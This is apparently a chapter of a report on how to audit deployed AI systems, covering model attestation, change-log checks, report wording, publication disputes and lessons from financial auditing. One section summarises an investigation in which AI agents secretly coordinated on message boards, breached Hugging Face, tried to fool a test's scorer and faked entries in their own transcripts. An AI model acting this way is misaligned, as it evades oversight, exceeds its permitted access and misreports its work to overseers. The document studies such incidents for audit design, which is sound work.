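Cryptographic checks can identify a model directly, while statistical tests rely on its behaviour. The simplest cryptographic check is a signed hash, the same kind of fingerprint that protects the audit log. The developer hashes the audited model's weights and signs the result, and anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute the hash and compare.

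A signed hash proves which file the developer approved, but not that the product runs that file. It also doesn't show how much a difference matters, since a harmless change of file format alters the hash as completely as a new model would.

Remote attestation links the file to a running machine. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
2. The machine measures the software and the weights it has loaded, by computing their hashes.
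3. The processor signs those hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the audit endpoint.

The random number shows that the statement is new. If the hashes match, the auditor knows that this machine had loaded the audited software and weights when it signed the statement. The auditor still needs evidence that customers' requests reach that machine. The company can provide it by making each customer's encrypted connection end inside the protected environment, so that the attested software answers their requests.

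Cai and colleagues measured the cost with a small Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H100 processor.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |

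The second row matters most for a busy service, and there the protected system lost less than 3 per cent of its output. Customers would hardly notice an extra 11 milliseconds. These figures look encouraging, but a frontier model runs on many processors, and the experiment didn't measure how much protecting the traffic between them would slow the model.

Attestation requires the company to own suitable hardware, run its service inside the protected environment and answer the auditor's requests. Everyone must also trust the hardware manufacturer. Because a hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does, someone has to establish that separately. Cai and colleagues conclude that the software needs to be open source and that the industry needs a way to distribute trusted hashes. If a deployer buys its model from a developer, only the developer or its cloud provider can attest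 to the model.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. For each answer, it then generates a proof that anyone can check against the commitment. The auditor doesn't have to trust the hardware or its manufacturer, but someone must still confirm that the committed weights are those of the audited model.

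The difficulty is that these proofs are slow to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which one proof took 41 minutes for an image model with 68 million parameters. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that by 2024 a system called zkLLM needed several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many, and that each proof took up about 200 kilobytes. At five minutes each, proofs for 680 answers would take about 57 hours on one such system. That speed might be tolerable for spot-checking a few answers, but not for proving every reply to every customer.

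TOPLOC uses a compact fingerprint of the model's computation in place of a full proof. This greatly reduces the extra work, but the provider still has to take part. For now, attestation is more practical for a company willing to cooperate. An auditor without that cooperation has to rely on comparing answers.

### Deployment records and change logs

Companies keep deployment records for their own engineering purposes. An auditor can ask for records showing which versions of the model, system prompt, filters and tools were live on each day of the audit, when each one changed, who approved the change and which servers or regions received it. The auditor then compares these records with the settings of the audit endpoint.

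Records can explain why a system changed, which statistical tests alone can't do. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2026 matched an entry in Together AI's public change log. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who had audited the first model and didn't read the log would have kept relying on that audit.

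The company writes the log, which is an obvious weakness. A matching entry proves only that someone recorded the right version, and the server may be running a different one. The log also cannot be expected to include unauthorised changes by employees, like those in the Grok incidents.

Auditors can reduce this problem by checking the log in both directions. First, they pick entries from the log and confirm that the live system has those settings, which tests whether the entries are true. Then they start from something outside the log, such as a file on a production server or an alert from the monitoring methods above, and look for the entry that explains it. If there is none, the log may be incomplete. Auditors should choose the samples themselves and take some records directly from the deployment software, which creates them automatically, instead of relying on a manager's summary.

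This check needs the most help from staff, who have to open the records and explain them. If the product is built on another company's model, both companies need to help. The deployer can show which model name it requested, but only the developer's records show which weights were served under that name on a given day. The auditor should ask for the developer's agreement before the audit starts, since Chauvin and colleagues' experience suggests that providers are reluctant to discuss changes afterwards.

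### When the weights match but the system doesn't

Even perfect evidence about the weights covers only part of the system users get. The same model can refuse a request under one system prompt and answer it under another. A filter can block an answer the model would have given, and a tool can make a payment in response to text that would be harmless on its own. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against "abstraction errors", meaning conclusions about a whole system or organisation drawn from one component.

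The auditor therefore has to check each part in a way that suits it.

| Part of the system | How a mismatch might show up | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Small shifts across many kinds of answer | An attested hash |
| System prompt | Different refusals, tone or advice | The live text, or its hash in the attestation |
| Filters | More or fewer blocked messages | Live settings and a log of the filters' verdicts |
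| Tools | The same request leads to a different action | The live list of tools and records of their use |
| Documents the system looks up | Outdated or missing facts | Dates and hashes of the live files |
| Randomness settings | Answers vary more or less than expected | The live configuration |
| Routing of requests | Differences by region, account or time of day | Server logs for a sample of customer requests |

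An attestation can cover several of these parts if the company includes them in the measurement, for example by hashing the system prompt and filter settings together with the weights. The auditor needs a list of what the company hashed, because "attested" might refer only to the model. Parts that run on other machines, such as an outside payment tool, need their own evidence.

Auditors can easily overlook that a company may route users to different versions of a system. It may try an update on 5 per cent of its customers or run different versions in different countries, so an auditor testing through three customer accounts in one city could miss the update. The auditor should first get the list of live versions from the deployment records, then open accounts that reach each one, or limit the conclusion to the versions tested.

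Some differences are deliberate and harmless. A safeguards-off version should refuse less than the product, so comparing their refusal rates would be pointless. The auditor can instead confirm that both use the same underlying weights and that only the agreed safeguards are missing. If the developer removed the refusals by further training, the weights and their hashes will differ. The auditor then needs the training records that connect the two versions, and tests of ordinary ability to check that the extra training didn't make the audited model less capable than the product.

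## Reporting findings, resolving disputes and keeping conclusions current

Suppose Ana Ruiz has finished testing the home insurer's claims assistant and confirmed that the audit endpoint matches the product. She has 189,680 graded conversations and six months of approval records. The insurer's regulator will probably never look at that evidence, so it has to rely on her report.

### What a report must contain

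Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers deciding whether to rely on a report also need to know which system the auditor tested, what the company withheld and when the conclusions stop applying.

| Part | Ruiz's entry |
|---|---|
| Claims tested | For each of 40 types of loss, the assistant wrongly says the policy excludes it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations; a human handler approves every refusal before the customer receives it |
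| Criteria | At most one failure in 4,742 conversations for each type; for every refusal, an approval time earlier than the sending time |
| System version | Version 4.2 on one frozen version of the developer's model, 5 to 18 March 2027 |
| Access received and refused | Everything in the credential, except that the insurer withheld the full records of two refusals because those customers are suing it |
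| Methods | Invented customers; automatic grading, with 2,000 replies also graded by hand; comparison with customer accounts; approval and sending times for all 9,140 refusals |
| Conclusion | One finding for each claim, as worded below |
| Level of confidence | 95 per cent for the first claim, counting sampling error only; for the second, as good as the insurer's log |
| Conditions of validity | Version 4.2, its settings and the approval procedure stay the same; 2 April 2028 at the latest |

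The criteria need the most care. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines them as conditions that an auditor can observe or verify and that are precise enough to support an unambiguous opinion. It also says they should be public. If Ruiz's criterion were that the assistant "treats customers fairly", she and the insurer could argue for months about whether the assistant had met it.

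Leaving out the system version can mislead readers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Someone who read only that AISI had tested the model might assume the tests covered the released version.

Ruiz's 95 per cent figure covers only chance variation in which conversations she ran. It doesn't account for a faulty grading program or an incomplete log, so she has to describe those risks in words.

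### Two ways to word the same result

Suppose 39 of the 40 types of loss meet the criterion. The exception is burst pipes, for which the assistant wrongly told four of 4,742 customers that the policy excluded the damage. Nine of the 9,140 refusals went out before a handler approved them. Ruiz also notices that handlers approved 1,900 refusals less than five seconds after their previous approval.

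A badly worded conclusion would be:

> The assistant is accurate and treats customers fairly, and human oversight of refusals is effective.

A better one would be:

> Version 4.2 met the criterion for 39 of 40 types of loss. We could not confirm the insurer's claim for burst pipes. We found four failures in 4,742 conversations, but the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 520. The claim that a handler first approves every refusal is false, because nine of 9,140 refusals reached customers before approval. The insurer withheld the full records of two of those nine. We did not test whether handlers read the refusals they approve, but they approved 1,900 of them less than five seconds after the previous one.

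Ruiz never tested fairness, and approval times can't show that oversight is effective. The insurer could still defend the first version by pointing out that 99.9 per cent of refusals had approval in time, but a customer with a burst pipe would learn nothing from it.

It would be just as wrong to write that the assistant fails the standard on burst pipes. Four failures in 4,742 is about 1 in 1,190, which is slightly better than the insurer promised. The sample doesn't disprove the promise, but it is too small to confirm it. The claim about approvals is different because a single late approval makes it false.

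### Correcting a report and approving it

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Under the Illinois act, the developer makes the redactions. It would be safer for the auditor to write both versions and keep the claims, criteria, refused access, conclusions and conditions identical in each. Only supporting detail would differ, such as the exact phrases that confuse the assistant. The public version can also include a hash of the full one, so a regulator who later receives the full report can check that nobody has changed it.

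The company should see a draft first, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose the insurer shows that two of the nine late refusals were test letters to its own staff. Ruiz changes nine to seven, and the claim is still false. If the insurer instead asks her to replace "false" with "substantially accurate", it is disputing her judgement. She can decline, and the insurer can publish its reply next to her report.

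The difference between a right to correct a report and a right to approve it becomes clear when the company doesn't respond. If the insurer can only correct the report, it has, say, ten working days to send corrections with evidence, and Ruiz publishes on the eleventh even if it hasn't replied. A right to approve would let the insurer block the report by not replying, because she couldn't publish until it agreed.

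A broad enough right to redact a report can amount to a right to approve it. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public, so a company allowed to remove any non-public information can remove most of the report. OpenAI had this kind of power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A programme should list the kinds of secret a company may remove and require a reason for each removal. If the auditor objects, the programme's operator can read the passage and decide within a few days whether the company may remove it.

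METR had already tried a narrower arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's announcement, METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. So METR may have to publish a conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

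### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents on an OpenAI hacking test found a way to message each other and together breached Hugging Face. The outside investigation of the breach is the best documented example so far, compromises included, of an independent report on a frontier developer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms and limitations at length in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit.

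On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

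The three researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and work with what they received.

For the researchers' first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way is likely to contain too many agents that joined the attack and too few that did not. The researchers noted this gap in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back. The initial two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. On the last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

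To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 can't detect a very small gap, but other auditors could use the same method wherever a company holds two records of the same events.

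Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues could answer several questions with some confidence. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also faked entries in their own transcripts. The researchers found clear cases of this in about 7 per cent of transcripts, all small experiments, and could not rule out subtler ones.

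They could not say why the models behaved this way or whether it would happen again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier proposed that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

The most awkward limitation is that the researchers did much of their analysis with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A programme should let auditors analyse such records with a model from a different company, under whatever security measures the auditee reasonably needs.

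OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it had agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work. The report opens with their statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

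Those redactions do little harm, because a reader can see where most of them are. The changes that Wijk and colleagues made to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI are harder to assess. In a footnote, they say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

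This is unusually candid, and it shows how a company can influence a report without removing any facts. A right to correct facts would not have covered emphasis or tone. But OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident fell outside California's mandatory reporting rules. Three researchers who expected never to be invited again might have been even more cautious.

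### The October dispute over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, both familiar with the negotiations, said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

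The companies say they worry that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two laboratories at once. The second is a reasonable precaution, but having an employee in the room would make it much harder to interview staff.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

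Anthropic's distinction is open to question. A new evaluator might well reveal a secret by accident, but the programme could address this risk by letting Anthropic redact listed secrets. A right to approve the whole report gives Anthropic more control than this purpose requires, and it applies to the firms in the weakest position to resist. It also weakens the case for admitting new firms, since relying parties would have less reason to trust their reports.

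OpenAI's position is closer to a right to redact than a right to approve, but it does not settle what counts as confidential. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. One person with knowledge of past dealings said the information companies most want to protect can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

Evaluators had already published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted by CNBC (2026) that no standard yet settles these terms.

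Some of the later agreements are more open. One lets Transluce publish a list of what OpenAI refused to give it. Every programme could adopt this term immediately, since a list of refusals needn't reveal what the refused documents contain.

### Staff who talk to auditors

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak connect their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI rejects that explanation.

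Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

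OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a serious breach beyond what the three had described in their open letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR each had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. Wang's account differs from the other two in that she said the reason she was given concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

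Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter, and METR declined to comment. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since METR is one of the four assessors in the November agreements that ITPro reported. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and employees may avoid assessors even if their company has signed a generous access agreement.

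A claims handler at the insurer might face the same choice on a smaller scale. She knows her team approves refusals in batches at the end of a shift, which would explain the 1,900 rapid approvals. If she isn't sure whether telling Ruiz would count as a leak, she will probably say nothing.

The programme's terms should therefore state, before the audit starts, that any employee may answer an admitted auditor's questions on matters within scope. Exceptions should name specific items, such as passwords and customers' medical records, because a ban on sharing "sensitive information" could cover almost anything. Ruiz is already bound by confidentiality, so an employee who tells her something within scope has not leaked it. If she passes it on improperly, she is responsible for the breach.

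An employee in Korbak's position needs more protection because their job is to hand over information. The company should give its contact person a written description of what they may share and who decides doubtful cases. The contact and the auditor can then keep a joint list of what they exchange. If the company later alleges a leak, both sides can check the list, which also protects the company against a contact who shares too much.

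Staff should be able to speak to the auditor without a manager present, and the company should agree not to ask who said what. If it wants to discipline someone over contact with the auditor, it should give written reasons and tell the programme's operator first. The auditor should disclose in the report if it lost a source this way. The company should still be able to dismiss staff for unrelated misconduct, such as reading an executive's email without permission. The operator can't replace an employment tribunal, but it can at least make sure somebody outside the company knows about the dispute.

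### A duty to publish: New York's hiring law

Companies can't negotiate over publication if a law requires it, but New York City's experience suggests that such a requirement achieves little when nobody knows which companies must comply. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results.

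In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these summaries as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted the notice the law requires for applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, and those that decide it doesn't have nothing to post. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. Nearly all the posted audits showed results above a common threshold below which discrimination is suspected, so employers with worse results may have decided not to publish.

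In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A publication duty would be easier to enforce if every company above a certain size had to file something, even just a signed statement explaining why it uses no such tool. An inspector could then look for missing filings and check a sample of the exemptions.

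### When a conclusion stops applying

Local Law 144 makes audits expire after a year. A fixed period is simple, but an AI product can change completely before it ends. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want it to lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds. They match the type of review to how quickly each part of the company changes.

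Periodic review suits slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists periodic exercises, one for February to March 2026 and another for August to October. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports. OpenAI endorsed a version that did not go as far.

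Event-triggered review follows a new release or a serious incident, and continuous review is the automatic monitoring that runs between audits.

For the insurer, Ruiz could set the following rules in her report.

| Change | Effect | What restores the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | Suspends the finding on wrong exclusions | A full repeat of the conversations |
| System prompt or filters | Suspends the same finding | A short check for provisional use, then a full repeat |
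| Policy documents on bicycles | Suspends the result for bicycles only | A repeat for that type of loss |
| A new tool that can send letters | Suspends both findings | A full repeat, plus a check that letters still wait for approval |
| Approval software or procedure | Suspends the finding on approvals | A month of records under the new procedure |
| A serious incident, or an unexplained monitoring alert | Suspends whatever it might affect | A written review by the auditor |
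| The website's colours or layout | None | Nothing needed |

The insurer has to notify Ruiz before making any change on the list, and she decides whether the finding still holds. The programme's operator should show the finding's current status on a public page, because a regulator who downloaded the report in April won't otherwise know that the finding lapsed in June.

Strict rules about when a conclusion expires can make it of little use. Repeating the full test at 20 conversations a minute takes about six and a half days. If the insurer changed its system prompt every fortnight, the finding on exclusions would be valid only about half the time, and the insurer would be paying for testing during the rest.

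A short check of 300 conversations for each of the 40 types is a reasonable compromise, and Ruiz could finish it overnight. If she saw no failures, she could be 95 per cent confident that each type fails less than 1 time in 100. The check would catch a serious fault in the new prompt but wouldn't support the original claim of 1 in 1,000. The status page should therefore call the finding provisional and give the weaker figure until she completes a full repeat.

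Findings about the past don't expire in this way. The late refusals remain a fact whatever software the insurer installs next, and a new model wouldn't change what the agents did to Hugging Face. If such a finding turns out to be wrong, the auditor should publish a dated correction that explains what changed, and keep the original available so that anyone who relied on it can see which parts were corrected.

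## How the programme compares with financial auditing

Designers of AI audit programmes borrow heavily from financial auditing. The Illinois act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", and Brundage and colleagues model their proposed overseer on the American body that inspects accounting firms. Investors have relied on private auditors for generations, and regulators now publish figures on how often audits are deficient.

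### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Until 2002, American audit firms mostly policed each other through peer review. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits and kept large debts out of its accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

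Andersen's staff shredded documents about Enron as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing listed companies. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost no business left.) WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed an even larger fraud in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

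Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron shows how financial dependence undermines oversight. Andersen's fees from Enron make that plausible, but they don't explain why Deloitte, which had no Enron fees to lose, gave Andersen's quality controls a clean peer review weeks after the bankruptcy. Firms that review each other have a separate reason to be lenient, so Congress gave the job of inspecting auditors to a body outside the profession.

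### The rules for listed companies

That body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. According to the SEC (2026), the PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms, and sets auditing standards.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company, and the PCAOB can refuse the application. The application covers the firm's clients, fees, accountants and disciplinary history. But a relying party can learn little about a firm's experience from its registration. CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 863 of the 1,444 registered firms do none of the audits the PCAOB oversees.

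The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. It must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026 it published withheld parts of two earlier reports because the problems remained (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a reason to fix problems before they become public.

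Sarbanes-Oxley also bans auditors from selling a client many other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and financial software design. They can give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. This committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so the executives who prepared the accounts don't choose who checks them. The lead partner must hand over the audit after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely.

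At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting. For example, it checks whether anyone confirms that the prices in the billing system are right. If nobody does, the accounts might still be correct this year, but only by luck.

Investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in a share offering without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the auditor has to show that it investigated reasonably. They generally do have to prove intent or recklessness when they sue over an ordinary annual report. Regulators can also fine or bar auditors. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the firm BF Borgers for fabricated documentation and widespread audit failures that affected more than 1,500 filings, according to National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* (2026).

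Borgers' clients then had to find new auditors. One of them, NEXT-ChemX, filed its 2024 accounts without an audit opinion and didn't get one until September 2026. The company had blamed an earlier delay on the workload of its new auditor, which had taken on many other former Borgers clients. If an AI programme had only three firms able to test for biological weapons risks and barred one, the other two could easily be overloaded in the same way.

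A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to punish. Andersen's collapse left four very large firms, known as the Big Four. In 2005 federal prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three.

The United Kingdom and the European Union go further on rotation. EU law normally requires a listed company to change its audit firm after ten years, although a member state can allow twenty if the company invites competing bids. The UK requires new bids after ten years and a new firm after twenty. Koivula and Tlaie want AI assessors to rotate similarly. That would make assessors less familiar with the developers they assess, but a programme with few competent firms might have to replace a good assessor with a worse one.

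British law is stricter than American law about auditors' access and more lenient about companies' controls. A UK auditor has a legal right to see a company's books and question its employees, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor commits a crime. American law also forbids company officers to mislead an auditor. A British company's board makes its own declaration about its controls, and the law does not require an auditor's opinion on them.

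### How a financial auditor gets evidence

A financial auditor reads contracts, invoices and bank records, interviews staff and watches the company count its stock. The auditor also gets evidence from outsiders, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance. The bank replies directly to the auditor so that the company can't alter the reply.

Financial auditors adopted much of their practice of checking evidence directly after being deceived. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets claimed by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, didn't exist. Its auditors had neither inspected the stock nor written to the supposed customers, and the profession soon made both procedures standard. Direct checks still fail when an auditor accepts other evidence in their place. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, relied for years on documents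 from a trustee, and the company collapsed in 2020 over €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed.

Auditors cannot check every invoice, so they first decide how large an error must be to matter. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often start from 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, but SEC staff have long warned against relying on a percentage alone, because a small error can make a loss look like a profit.

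Suppose a company has a profit of $100 million, which makes $5 million material. To leave room for errors elsewhere, the auditor decides to tolerate no more than $3 million of error in the $150 million that customers owe. One common method picks individual dollars at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so large invoices are more likely to come up. If the auditor finds no errors, the sample needed for 95 per cent confidence is roughly:

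*n* = 3 × $150 million / $3 million = 150

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. The sample of 2,995 conversations in Ana Ruiz's zero-failure plan for the insurer's claims assistant is based on the same factor. The accountant needs only 150 invoices because $3 million is 2 per cent of the total, whereas the insurer promised an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Auditors of AI systems will often need far larger samples than accountants do because they must test for much lower failure rates.

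Accountants can also reduce the sample by relying on good internal controls. They think of the risk of a wrong opinion as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If the auditor assumes that the first two are 100 per cent, detection risk must be 5 per cent, which requires testing 150 invoices. If tests of the controls justify a control risk of 50 per cent, detection risk can rise to 10 per cent, and about 115 invoices are enough. AI auditors have no accepted way to reduce a sample on the strength of good controls, so nobody can say how many fewer conversations Ruiz could review given the insurer's good procedure for approving updates.

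When a company refuses access, the auditor's opinion changes. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same, except for a named problem. An adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

Under ISA 705, the international standard, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion if the possible effects are material but confined to part of the accounts. If the effects could extend to the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion or, where practicable, resigns. The PCAOB's standard, AS 3105, is more direct about restrictions imposed by the client. If these significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

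The SEC won't accept an annual report in which the auditor disclaims an opinion, or qualifies one because evidence was missing. A listed company that denies its auditor access to evidence therefore can't meet its filing duties and may lose its listing, so companies take disclaimers seriously. An AI developer that refuses an auditor's request usually risks no more than an embarrassing paragraph in the audit report.

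### What the inspection results show

PCAOB inspectors check whether auditors did enough work to support their opinions. The main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

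| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 46 per cent of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2023, and in 39 per cent in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the figure for audits of brokerage firms was 66 per cent in 2025.

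An audit can be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a consumer goods company in which Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of some prices and used too small a sample to check one unit's revenue. The company's revenue may still have been correct. The PCAOB put none of Deloitte's three deficient audits that year in its category for opinions that turned out to be incorrect.

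The rates also don't describe all audits. The PCAOB chose 48 of Deloitte's 64 audits because they looked risky, and it read only part of each. It chose 12 at random in 2025 and another 12 in 2024 and found no deficiency of this kind in any of them, but a sample of 24 can't rule out a true rate of nearly 12 per cent.

Inspectors rely on the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, without access to the company's books or managers. An AI overseer that worked this way could find out whether an auditor had run the planned tests, but it would also need the frozen version of the system to find out whether the auditor had understood the system.

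CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025. It calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall from 20 to 8 per cent, and says the earlier trend pointed to 14 or 17 per cent. It also notes that the PCAOB dated all four firms' previous reports on the same day but spread the latest over nine weeks. Because firms can challenge draft findings in private, the post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some.

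The post calls any answer speculative, and other evidence makes the improvement look less strange. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and preliminary results for 2025 were already better before the new board took office. The PCAOB also warns that it inspects a different mix of audits each year, which the calculation of chance doesn't account for. The firms credit their investments in technology and staff. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts secret.

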